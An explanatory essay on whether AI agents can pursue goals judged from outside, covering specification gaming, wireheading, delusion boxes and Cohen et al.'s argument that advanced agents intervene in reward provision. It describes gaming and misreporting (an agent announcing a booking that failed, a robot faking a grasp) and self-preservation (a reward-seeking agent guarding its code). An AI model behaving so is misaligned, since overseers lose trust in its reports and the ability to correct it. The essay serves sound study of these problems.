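# Can AI agents pursue goals whose success is judged from outside?

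## What internal feedback and external standards are

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. People give agents tasks such as booking a flight, repairing a program or proving a theorem. An agent can choose its actions based only on the information that reaches it, but its success depends on something outside that information, such as a row in an airline's database or a maintainer's decision to accept the repaired code. Usually someone other than the agent judges whether it succeeded. Theorists and engineers have both studied whether a system guided by its own inputs can reliably bring about a result in the world.

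Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article in an online collection about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), illustrates the problem with a simple example. A person wants an agent to put an apricot on a plate. The agent receives video from a camera pointed at the room. It also receives a reward when the person, who is watching the plate, sees an apricot there and presses a button. As long as the button goes down when, and only when, a real apricot is on the plate, learning to cause button presses is equivalent to learning to supply apricots.

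Even this small set-up has four separate parts. The intended outcome is an apricot on the plate. The standard somebody actually applies is whether the thing on the plate looks like an apricot at a glance. The signal the agent receives is the camera picture and whatever number arrives when the button closes a circuit. The fourth part is the agent's own verdict on whether the job is done. Arbital's example doesn't include this verdict, but any agent that has to decide when to stop needs one. Usually the four agree, so nobody has a reason to distinguish them.

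The person's glance is an external standard, meaning a test of success that someone or something other than the agent applies, whether or not the agent ever learns the result. Internal feedback is any signal the agent can access and uses to guide its actions, including the camera picture, the reward and the agent's own verdict. A signal can be internal in this sense even if it comes from outside the agent. A button press comes from a person, and writers on reinforcement learning usually count the reward as part of the environment because the agent cannot set it at will. Either is internal feedback once it reaches the agent and the agent uses it to guide its actions.

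An agent can assess itself without having set its own goals. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates the question of whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour from the question of whether the criteria for success come from the agent or from outside. A robot might have a continuous, finely graded estimate of how close its gripper is to an apricot, even though someone else gave it the goal of putting the apricot on a plate. Agents that work for people are in this position more or less by definition.

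### Agents, policies and rewards

The usual definition of an agent is very broad. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, defines an agent as anything that perceives an environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. An observation, which the chapter calls a "percept", is what the sensors deliver at a given moment. The agent's choice of action can depend on its entire history of observations, but not on anything it hasn't perceived. A policy is the rule that maps that history to an action. For example, the whole policy of a toy vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares can be to suck if its current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other one.

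Most of the difficulty comes from the clause about what the agent hasn't perceived. A policy can receive pictures of an apricot and numbers that somebody sent after looking at it, but never the apricot itself.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually changes its policy so that the behaviour that brought high reward becomes more likely. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes the standard, idealised loop. The agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and each new action is a function of all the earlier actions, observations and rewards. In practice, the rewards often stop when training stops, and an agent at work then has only its observations and its own judgement to go on.

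Most agents now in use are built around language models, programs that learned to produce text from very large amounts of it. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about these systems, defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model writes a command, a program executes it, the result comes back as more text, and the model writes the next command. In place of sensor readings, the model receives the contents of files, error messages, web pages and the user's replies. An agent's transcript is the full record of what it wrote, did and read during a task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which it defines as the final state of the environment when the attempt ends.

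### How the four come apart

The standard used to judge an agent can differ from the outcome its designer intended. *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a vacuum cleaner scored by the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. It can maximize that score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it back on the floor, and cleaning it up again. The score accurately measures the dirt collected, but the designer wanted a clean floor. Russell and Norvig suggest awarding a point for each clean square at each moment, on the principle that a score should describe what one wants in the environment, not how one expects the agent to behave.

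*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a real case in which an agent controlling a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the block upside down, which also raises the bottom face and is easier than picking the block up and placing it, a fairly hard task. Krakovna and colleagues use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

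Both of those standards were formulas, and one might hope that a person who simply looks would do better. But Arbital lists cheap fake apricots among the ways the fruit task can fail, and robotics produced something close to one. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, an account of training agents on people's judgements of their behaviour, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators' idea of the task was correct. They were looking from one angle, and from that angle the two situations matched. (The researchers dealt with this particular trick by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.)

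The standard and the signal can part company even when the standard is perfect. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. Nobody judging the robot would approve of this. The approval and the reading have just stopped having anything to do with each other. To express this, they write $\dot r$ for the true reward and $\hat r$ for the reward the agent observes, and connect the two by a corruption function that depends on the state $s$ the agent is in:

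$$\hat r = C_s(\dot r)$$

In the shower, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1, but in a state where the sensor works, it leaves the true reward unchanged. Similarly, in the apricot task, the agent might get hold of the button, change the signal a press sends, or take over the whole channel. An agent is wireheading when it changes its own reward or sensors instead of what they were meant to report.

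Everitt and colleagues use the same formula for a boat-racing game in which an agent circled a small lagoon, hit the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race. The formula covers this case because $\dot r$ stands for what the designers intended, so any departure from it counts as corruption, whether it began in the scoring rule or in the hardware. This is convenient for proving theorems, but it hides a difference that matters to someone trying to repair the system. The boat's score reached the agent exactly as the game computed it, so a better scoring rule would have corrected the boat's behavior, but it would not help with a wet sensor.

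The signal an agent receives also differs from the agent's own verdict. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", though success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. If there is no reservation, the booking tool may have returned an error and the agent announced success anyway. In that case, the signal was correct and the agent's verdict contradicted it. Or the tool may have returned a confirmation number even though the database never saved the row, so the agent's verdict matched a signal that was wrong. Both cases are false successes, meaning claims of completion that the state of the system contradicts, but closer attention to the tool's reply could have prevented only the first.

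Insects make a similar mistake. Russell and Norvig's example in *Intelligent Agents* is the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If something takes the ball on the way, the beetle still makes the motions of plugging the nest without it.

Cases like these are one reason not to define success by the agent's own opinion. The first edition of *Intelligent Agents* considered asking the agent how happy it was with its performance, but rejected the idea because some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves. The later edition adds that, under such a definition, an agent could become perfectly rational just by deluding itself. An agent's opinion might still be decent evidence of success, depending on the agent and the task.

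The four can still agree for a long time. Arbital illustrates this with a toy model, which the article describes as untested. Variables $E_1, \ldots, E_n$ describe the environment, and $E_1$ is 1 when the apricot is on the plate. The agent receives a complicated percept $S$ (the camera) and a simple one $R$ (the reward). During training, a limit on the agent's actions keeps the variables from $E_{m+1}$ onwards at zero, and while they are zero, $R$ equals $E_1$. Once the limit is removed, some settings of those variables produce a reward without an apricot on the plate, and the agent can reach them more easily than it can put an apricot there. The goals "make $R$ equal 1" and "make $E_1$ equal 1" lead to the same actions throughout training, so a perfect training record is consistent with either.

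### Proxies, verifiers and their errors

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the intended outcome. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes the task a designer wants a system to perform, the proxy objective the designer specifies so that the system can learn the task, and what the system then does. For language models, predicting the next word of a text is a proxy for responding sensibly to any prompt. CSET calls this proxy powerful, though far from perfect. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height is associated with ability, but a team chosen this way will tend to disappoint. Goodhart's law is the general tendency of a measure to become a less reliable guide to its target once someone optimises it.

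A verifier is the procedure that decides whether an attempt counts as a success. It may be a program, a model or a person, such as the person with the button. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifiers used in training language models, sorts the automatic kinds by what they compare a response with. Answer checkers extract a final answer and compare it with a key. Execution-based checkers run the response, for example by running unit tests on a program or checking a formal proof with the proof checker Lean. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge a response against a reference.

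Any of these can err in two directions. A false positive is an attempt that the verifier passes although the intended outcome was not reached, like a wax apricot that earns a button press. A false negative is a success that the verifier rejects: the answers "1/2" and "0.5" are equal, but a checker that compares strings of characters may not accept one for the other. If $r^*$ is the reward the designer intends and $\tilde r$ the reward the verifier gives, Gupta and Joshi define the two error rates as

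$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$$

The first, $\rho^+$, is the share of failures that pass, and the second is the share of successes that don't. $\rho^+$ is different from the share of passes that are undeserved, which is often much larger. Suppose an agent attempts the apricot task 100 times and puts a real apricot on the plate in 20 of them. The verifier is a person who presses the button for every real apricot and for 10% of the failures. That person presses the button 28 times, and 8 of the presses (29%) are mistakes. If the same person, with the same error rates, judges a worse agent that succeeds only 10 times in 100, there are 19 presses, of which 9 (47%) are mistakes.

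Measuring a verifier's errors also requires knowing which attempts really failed. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on finding flaws in verifiers before training begins, uses the term "silent false positive" for an incorrect answer that the verifier accepts. It counts these errors by comparing a buggy verifier with a stricter one, which it calls a working proxy for correctness, not a proof of it. Similarly, to count the wax apricots that got past the person with the button, someone has to bite them, and that person is a second verifier who also makes errors.

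Whether something is an error depends on what the designer intended. Gupta and Joshi note that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a good result if only the answer matters, but a false positive if the reward was supposed to reflect valid reasoning. Anthropic reports a harder case, in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while working on a simulated flight-booking problem. The model failed the test as written, but in Anthropic's view it had produced a better solution for the user. The failing grade is a false negative if the intended outcome is the customer's, but an airline that had written the policy and meant it might well say the grade was right. More than one person involved in a task can have a claim to decide its intended outcome.

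### Three questions in one

Whether agents can pursue goals whose success others judge is three separate questions, and answering one doesn't answer the others.

The apricot agent will only ever receive pictures and numbers, which raises the question of whether it can have a goal about the outside world or can only aim at pictures and numbers. Textbooks usually score agents by states of the environment, but that doesn't settle the question. An observer uses the performance measure to grade the agent, and the agent may contain nothing that corresponds to that measure.

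The "reward hypothesis" holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out to specify the conditions on goals under which this is true. But even if some reward could express a goal perfectly, feedback may fail to teach an agent that goal if the agent receives a different reward, or one that fits several goals equally well. What the agent pursues also depends on how it uses the reward. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx proposes that in animals the reward signal is evidence about an underlying value, which the mind tries to estimate and optimises for instead of the signal. An artificial agent that worked like that would treat a button press as evidence about apricots, whereas the agent in the simplest reinforcement-learning theory would treat the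 press itself as the goal.

Even when an agent has exactly the right goal, it is a further question whether anyone, including the agent, can tell when the goal has been reached. For example, an agent directed at real apricots may have a camera too blurry to identify them. The same question applies to systems that nobody would describe as having goals. A ten-line script that writes a flight reservation into a database has no concept of a flight, but an airline clerk can check its work in a few seconds.

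## Whether a goal can be about the world and not only about a sensor

A household thermostat may be the simplest device that anyone has seriously credited with a goal. It switches a boiler on or off depending only on whether its sensor reads above or below a set point. The room affects the thermostat only through that sensor, just as the apricot affects the fruit-serving agent only through a picture and a button press. So although people say that the thermostat keeps the room at 20 °C, one could equally say that it keeps its reading at 20 °C and that the warm room is a side effect. If the second description is the right one for a thermostat, it might be right for every system that works through sensors, including people.

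### Dennett's thermostat

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argued that anything whose behaviour can be reliably predicted from the "intentional stance" genuinely has beliefs and desires. Taking this stance towards an object means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Even a thermostat just about qualifies. A lectern does not, because we already know it will stay put, so describing it as wanting to stay there adds no predictive power.

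Dennett then withdraws most of the beliefs he granted the thermostat. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism, unchanged inside, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different inputs and outputs. At most, we can say it believes that some A is too F or too G, and that doing K will make the A more F, where what each letter stands for depends on what the mechanism is connected to.

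Now suppose an engineer gives the device an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so that the occupants can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. The engineer also gives it more to do, such as buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to another job. Dennett describes the result as "a two-way constraint of growing specificity". A given internal state suits only a very particular environment, and if the device is moved to a new environment, it detects the difference and its internal state changes. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is workable in practice, and at that point Dennett is willing to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

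In principle, even a person's thoughts can always be interpreted as being about something else. Dennett borrows Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet exactly like this one except in some respect too fine for anyone to notice. A person moved there overnight would never know, much as the thermostat works the same way whether it regulates temperature or train speed. So what the person's thoughts are about depends partly on where they live and which boiler is in their cellar. Dennett thinks the difference between thermostats and people is enormous but still one of degree, with "no magic moment" between them.

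*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* is less willing to attribute goals to a thermostat at all. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those episodes. Saying that the animal wants food therefore captures a pattern that physiology would miss. A plain thermostat does badly by this standard, since one mechanical explanation covers everything it does. The standard favours a coding agent, which can respond to an error message, a failing test or a user's complaint with quite different repairs.

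The states of such an agent fit a world of files, programs and error messages, and nobody could rewire it to run a train. We can therefore use Dennett's constraint to identify which surroundings its states are about, but not to determine whether they are about the working program or the line of text reporting that the tests passed, because both belong to the same surroundings.

### The snake and the image of the snake

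Philosophers of mind call this the distality problem. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, explains it with a toad. Certain cells in the toad's midbrain fire when a worm goes by, and the firing seems to represent the worm. But the worm causes a worm-shaped image on the retina, which causes the firing, so the problem is to explain why the firing doesn't represent the image instead.

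The function of the toad's cells doesn't by itself settle what they represent. According to a family of theories called teleosemantics, if a mechanism has the function of producing a state in response to something, the state represents that thing. Natural selection gives the mechanism its function. Selection favoured toads whose cells fired at worms, but the cells did so by firing at worm-shaped images, so the mechanism also has the function of responding to those images. In *Teleosemantics!*, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, adopts a more general version, in which a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. The same problem seems to arise for the apricot agent, because apricots and pictures of them always occurred together in its training.

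Fred Dretske's answer, which Garson defends, depends on how many routes lead from the object to the internal state. Some bacteria find north with a single internal magnet, and Dretske conceded that there is no principled way to say which link in the causal chain their internal state represents. But when an animal can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, either one produces the same internal state. On this view, the state is about the snake, which both routes have in common, rather than the image or the sound.

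Dretske responds to the objection that the state represents "snake-shaped image or rattling sound" by pointing out that some animals learn new cues. A kangaroo rat might learn to recognise the snake by smell, and later by something else. The list of triggers is then not fixed, and only the snake stays constant as the list grows. Peter Schulte's solution relies instead on perceptual mechanisms, such as those that keep a ball's apparent size steady while its image on the retina grows and shrinks, and on a rule against interpretations that join many alternatives with "or". Garson thinks this rule is ad hoc.

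If Dretske is right, extra sources of information can change what an AI agent's states represent, as well as reduce its error rate. An agent that learns about a flight reservation only from the booking tool's reply is in roughly the bacterium's position. An agent that can also query the database, open the customer's account and use new sources as they turn up is closer to the rat. But an agent could represent the reservation accurately and still care only about its grade.

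### How far away one must look

Adam Shimi, then writing a series of posts on what it means for a system to pursue a goal, turned from representation to the goals themselves. Shimi's *Locality of goals* (2020) asks how far from a system one must look to check whether its goal has been achieved. For the goal "my sensor reaches the number 23", one need look no further than the sensor. For "maintain the room at 23 °C" one must look around the room, and for "no death from cancer in the whole world" one must look nearly everywhere. If $r_{\min}$ is the radius of the smallest ball, centred on the system, that contains enough information to evaluate the goal, then locality is inversely proportional to it:

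$$L \propto \frac{1}{r_{\min}}$$

What a goal is about can be distant in time as well as space. Shimi imagines a robot that wants to maximise its twitching over the next second, another that looks two seconds ahead, and so on up to one that cares about all its future twitches. This differs from the usual contrast between short-term and long-term goals, because a lifelong goal may require only a narrow window of time to check at any given moment. For example, someone might want, at every hour of their life, to have an ice cream within four hours of that moment.

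Shimi combined the thermostat example with a classification that Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had suggested in conversation. Hubinger draws a boundary around the system and asks where the things its goal depends on lie relative to that boundary.

| What the goal depends on | Shimi's example |
|---|---|
| The environment | Most human goals |
| The input | A simple thermostat keeping its sensor's number above a threshold |
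| The output | A robot that just twitches, without even trying to keep twitching |
| The internals | A very depressed person who wants only to feel good |

Many goals depend on several of these at once. Shimi goes further than Dennett by putting the thermostat in the input row. Dennett thought the thermostat's state was about a particular boiler, in an impoverished sense, because someone had attached it to that boiler. Shimi takes the goal to be the sensor's state itself. On this view the thermostat would wirehead, since a sensor stuck at the right number would fully satisfy its goal.

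Shimi thinks neither end of the scale is safe. A system with a very local goal may tamper with its inputs. A system whose goal is about the environment has no reason to accept a false reading, but it has reasons to acquire resources and to destroy things its goal leaves out.

A comment under the post challenges the measurement because the distance needed to check a goal depends on how the world is arranged. Keeping a room above 23 degrees stops being a local goal if someone moves the room across the continent, or cuts it into four pieces and sends each to a separate galaxy. One could also cheat and make any goal local by placing a piece of the system next to whatever needs checking. The commenter expects that, after enough caveats to rule such cases out, nearly every environmental goal would score about zero and every other goal about one, so the measurement would add little. The measurement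 also treats a concern for one vase on the far side of the galaxy like a concern for the whole galaxy. The commenter suggests measuring the size of the relevant region separately from its distance.

Requiring certainty makes the problem worse, because no one can be completely sure of having eaten an ice cream. A magician or a virtual-reality machine might have fooled them, and even a search of the entire future wouldn't rule this out. So the commenter proposes asking how far the system must look to know, with probability greater than $p$, that it has achieved the goal. For the flight-booking agent, the tool's reply might be enough for 90%, a query to the database might bring it to 99%, and no amount of looking would bring it to 100%. The safety question is then how much certainty the system will seek. An agent that seeks too little stops at a misleading reply, and one that insists on certainty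 would never stop checking.

### Are there any environment goals?

The same comment ends by denying that environment goals exist. With its missing step filled in, the argument is this:

1. An agent can check only its inputs, its internal state (including its memory) and its outputs.
2. An agent can aim only at what it can check.
3. So every goal is a goal about inputs, internal state and outputs, and "environment goal" is shorthand for one that draws on all of them.

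The commenter concludes that people are "complex thermostats with internal state". A goal that depends on everything the agent has access to gives it the best protection against wireheading, but we should still expect the agent to wirehead unless it uses that protection well. This applies to people too. They may refuse to wirehead knowingly, but they deceive themselves without noticing, and on this view self-deception is a form of wireheading.

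Step 1 is close to the definition of a policy, and there is little point in disputing it. The trouble is in step 2. Let $w$ be a complete history of the world and $h(w)$ everything in that history that the agent can check. Let $G(w)$ be 1 if the agent's goal is met and 0 if it isn't. According to step 1, if $h(w_1) = h(w_2)$ then the agent can't tell the two histories apart. The conclusion requires something else:

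$$h(w_1) = h(w_2) \;\Rightarrow\; G(w_1) = G(w_2)$$

Human desires often seem to be about the world and not only about what a person can check. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines being an exile who worked hard to give his children a good start and who will never learn what became of them. Their lives go badly, partly through his mistakes. One is unemployable because of the education he chose, another has a breakdown, and a third becomes a petty thief. Everything the exile can check is the same as if they had flourished, yet his desire to be a successful parent is unfulfilled. Parfit adds that he would want it to be true even after his death that he had been a successful parent, although he could then never find out.

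Parfit was asking what makes a life go well for the person living it, and philosophers disagree about that. Preference-Hedonists count only what a person can detect by introspection, so for them the children's failure isn't bad for the exile. But they can say this without claiming that the exile wanted only a comforting belief. In *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, Farokhi Kakesh (2023) defends what she calls the standard view, on which the world satisfies a desire that $p$ exactly when $p$ is true, whether or not the person who has the desire knows it.

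A sceptic may answer that this is only how people talk, and that the belief is what moves them. To test this, suppose someone offers the exile either a transfer of money that will certainly help his children, with no news of them ever, or a pill that will permanently convince him that they are flourishing and make him forget taking it. If he aims only at his own states, the pill is the better offer, but many parents would send the money. They would choose while they could still tell the options apart, so a difference they could never check afterwards would affect what they did. This is compatible with step 1, since the parent chooses using only present information and memory.

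The sceptic can still say that the parent sends the money for the glow of having sent it. *The Stamp Collector* (Soares, 2015) discusses a similar claim about a robot that acts so as to end up with more stamps. Some philosophers insist that the robot can't really be choosing stamps and must be maximising an internal stamp counter. But if it is mysterious how a robot could choose outcomes with more stamps, it is equally mysterious how it could choose outcomes with a higher counter. A robot could make either choice by predicting the results of its actions and scoring the predictions. So a robot's use of a counter isn't evidence of what it is after, though the argument doesn't rule out a robot that maximises its counter.

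The commenter answers most of this objection earlier in the comment, by observing that an agent with a complicated goal usually has to check it by consulting its memory, since it can't perceive all the parts at once. As the commenter says, this needn't turn the goal into "make my memory reflect this outcome". Likewise, an agent can use its inputs and outputs to check a goal that isn't about them. The warning about wireheading also makes sense only if a reading can be wrong about something beyond itself. The comment is still right to warn, as a practical matter, that an agent that aims at the world can fool itself, and will do so fairly often unless it looks for signs that its inputs are misleading.

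Having a goal, being certain that it is met, and being reliable at meeting it are three different properties. People who leave money to a hospital in their wills have a goal about the hospital, but none of them will ever be certain that the money arrived. Their reliability depends on lawyers, banks and relatives, and a researcher with access to the hospital's accounts could measure it. The researcher might find that 98% of the gifts arrived, even though no donor saw one arrive. Someone can just as easily be certain without being reliable, like the exile who takes the pill.

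### Target states and success metrics

Some of the disagreement arises because "goal" can mean either a target state or a success metric. A *target state* is a state of the world that an agent's actions aim to bring about. A *success metric* is a quantity the agent uses to represent how valuable a state is. When a person eats an ice cream, eating it is the target state, and the success metric is the value conveyed by the brain's reward signal. In reinforcement learning, the target states are those the learned policy steers towards, and the success metric is the output of the reward function.

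While an agent learns, it gets better at estimating how much of the metric different courses of action will bring, and as a result it acquires target states. When it acts, it pursues those states. Animals learn and act at the same time throughout their lives. An AI model whose training has ended only acts, so it may find new ways to reach its target states but doesn't revise them.

This distinction answers much of the sceptic's case. A success metric must be available inside the agent to guide learning, but the target state need not be inside it. A person who learned to like ice cream through reward signals doesn't have to want reward signals. The distinction also makes sense of the claim, defended by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, that reward is not the optimisation target, in the sense that agents don't usually learn to pursue reward as such. A continually learning agent still seems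 to need some common quantity, if only to decide when trying something new is worth more than repeating what works.

Utility functions in economics tend to blur the distinction between an agent's target states and its reward, because one function both ranks the outcomes a person wants and measures how well they are doing. This is harmless when the person's preferences are taken as given, but it doesn't help explain how an agent came to have its preferences, which a trainer needs to know. The trainer wants the agent to end up with the right target states, and the reward that describes those states most closely isn't always the best one for getting the agent to adopt them.

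But the distinction doesn't identify a particular agent's target states. A button press is also a state of the world, so an agent that pursues presses has a target state in the same formal sense as one that pursues apricots. The definition also assumes that an agent's actions can be directed at one state of the world and not at another that always accompanies it, which is what Dretske was trying to explain. Finally, it leaves open what the metric is. A learning agent has some reason to distrust a reward it obtained by tampering if reward is only evidence of value, as de Font Reaulx proposes, but not if the reward is itself the value.

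One way to find out what an agent's goal is is to intervene and see how its behaviour changes. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes such tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. With the apricot agent, someone could cut the wire from the button. An agent whose goal is to get apricots onto the plate should keep serving them, while one whose goal is to register presses should stop or look for the break.

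Such tests are harder to interpret than they look. The older "cybernetic" theory treats having a goal as a property of how a system behaves. The philosopher Matthew Tugby finds it difficult to state this theory in terms of what the system would do under other conditions without admitting counterexamples or going in a circle. In the wire test, even an agent that wants only apricots on the plate might stop serving them when the signal goes dead, because it infers that the person has gone home and taken the plate.

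## Why feedback alone may not reveal which outcome was meant

An engineer can test what the apricot agent is pursuing by cutting the wire from the button and watching what the agent does. But a capable agent might tamper with the wire too. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) works out how four kinds of idealised agent would behave if they could rewrite their own inputs. In the apricot example, three of the four would stop trying to affect what was on the plate.

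### The delusion box

A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change an observation before receiving it. The inner environment, which contains the plate and the apricots, produces an observation $o^e_t$ at time $t$. This passes through the box, and what comes out is what the agent receives:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

Here $d_t$ is a program that the agent writes as part of its action. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. Nothing in the inner environment can read it, so nobody in the kitchen will react to it.

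The four agents plan the same way. Each considers every computable environment that fits its history, weights each by its prior probability, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The design follows AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no real computer could run. The agents differ in what counts as utility and in how they weight the future.

For the reinforcement-learning agent, utility is the reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation. It programs the box to deliver a constant 1. Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes perfect rewards in any world without a box. So the agent turns to the box at the latest when

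$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work switches by the time it is 67% sure of the box, while one that expects 0.9 may not switch until it is 91% sure. Raising the reward for honest work can therefore delay the switch, but won't prevent it unless honest work already receives the maximum reward.

The goal-seeking agent can also prefer faked success, even though its goal is part of its design rather than supplied from outside. Ring and Orseau define that goal as a function of the agent's observations, so a faked sequence of observations satisfies it as well as a real one. The agent's utility also halves with every step it takes, and faking is often quicker. If achieving the goal for real takes ten steps longer than faking it, the agent will prefer the box once it thinks there is more than about a one in a thousand chance that the box exists.

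The prediction-seeking agent earns utility whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It sets the box to produce something monotonous and predicts that.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as designed. Its utility rises as it rules out possible environments, so it looks for observations it can't predict. A box that plays back the agent's own program can't teach it anything about the inner environment, and while the box is running, it hides the real observations that could. Ring and Orseau conclude that the ideal version of this agent, which already knows the true environment, won't consistently use the box, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. (They present all these results as "statements" with supporting arguments and not as formal theorems.)

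The knowledge-seeking agent's utility, like that of the other agents, is a function of its history of actions and observations, so having a goal about the world isn't what sets it apart. It differs from them because it can't write for itself the inputs it values, since it would know in advance what they were going to be. This doesn't help someone who wants an apricot, because an agent that wants only to learn has no particular reason to provide one.

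The reinforcement-learning agent needs to fake only its reward, so it can leave its other observations intact and keep watching the world. This matters when Ring and Orseau drop the assumption that nothing can harm the agent and let the environment rewrite its code. In a simplified case, the ideal reward-seeking agent then acts exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code, because its reward is already at the maximum and it only has to keep anyone from changing that.

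*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of this family of agents, includes a simple version of the problem in a grid world. One tile lets the agent modify its sensors so that every reward reads as the largest whole number JavaScript can safely represent, roughly $10^{16}$. No amount of ordinary play can earn as much, and *AIXIjs* describes wireheading as "almost by definition" rational for an agent that maximises reward.

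Capping the reward may not prevent wireheading. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested a reward signal modelled on bodily needs, which stops once the need is met, on agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. In both tasks the agents wireheaded, ending their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving the task would have brought more reward at every setting the experimenters checked. So a learner can wirehead even where a perfect reward maximiser would not.

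As with the robot in the shower, a better scoring rule wouldn't fix this problem. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, one that calls for designs in which the agent can't gain control of its reward signal.

### When the message might be the goal

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent is defined to want reward, so it isn't very surprising that it gives itself reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, start from an agent that seems more promising because it doesn't know its goal and treats what it observes as information about that goal. They find that even this agent can never distinguish the reward signal from what the signal refers to. It may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation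 can refute this.

In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number is always an accurate report of how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. This assumes away every problem of choosing the right standard. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits from the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Now the agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways:

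- The *distal* hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box.
- The *proximal* hypothesis is that reward equals the number the camera sees.

If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both explanations fit the agent's history perfectly. To tell them apart, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, because the equipment sets the reward from what the camera sees.

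No such test could have favored the distal hypothesis. Let $b_t$ be the number on the box, $c_t$ the number in front of the camera and $r_t$ the reward. The proximal hypothesis predicts $r_t = c_t$, which the wiring guarantees, so it is always right. The distal hypothesis predicts $r_t = b_t$, which is right only when $b_t = c_t$. It can therefore tie with the proximal hypothesis but never beat it, however much accurate training data there is.

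The following example applies this to the apricot agent. The numbers are invented for illustration. After training, the agent gives probability 0.9 to "apricot", the hypothesis that reward comes from an apricot's being on the plate. It gives 0.1 to "signal", the hypothesis that reward comes from the button's circuit closing, whatever is on the plate. Another ten thousand properly served apricots would leave these probabilities unchanged, since both hypotheses predict a reward each time. Then the agent presses the button itself while the plate is empty, and a reward arrives. "Apricot" gave this a probability of 0.01, to allow for the occasional fault, and "signal" gave it a probability of about 1. By Bayes' rule,

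$$P(\text{signal} \mid \text{reward, no apricot}) = \frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.92$$

A second test with the same result would raise the probability of "signal" to about 0.999. But if the agent had started with a probability of one in ten thousand, the first test would have raised it only to about 1%, and the agent might not have thought the test worth running.

### The six assumptions

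Cohen and colleagues' argument that an advanced agent would run such a test, and then act on the result with disastrous consequences, rests on six assumptions. In plain words they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. An agent that plans under uncertainty is likely to weigh the costs and benefits of learning more, and to act rationally on the answer.
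3. The agent is unlikely to have a large built-in bias towards the distal hypothesis and against the proximal one.
4. Testing the two hypotheses against each other costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably bring it about.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible.

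Cohen supports Assumption 1, on forming hypotheses, with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, the agent has to spend its first few attempts at each game working out what earns points. An agent trained on a single narrow task may never need to do this, so the assumption is more plausible for agents that people would use for varied work.

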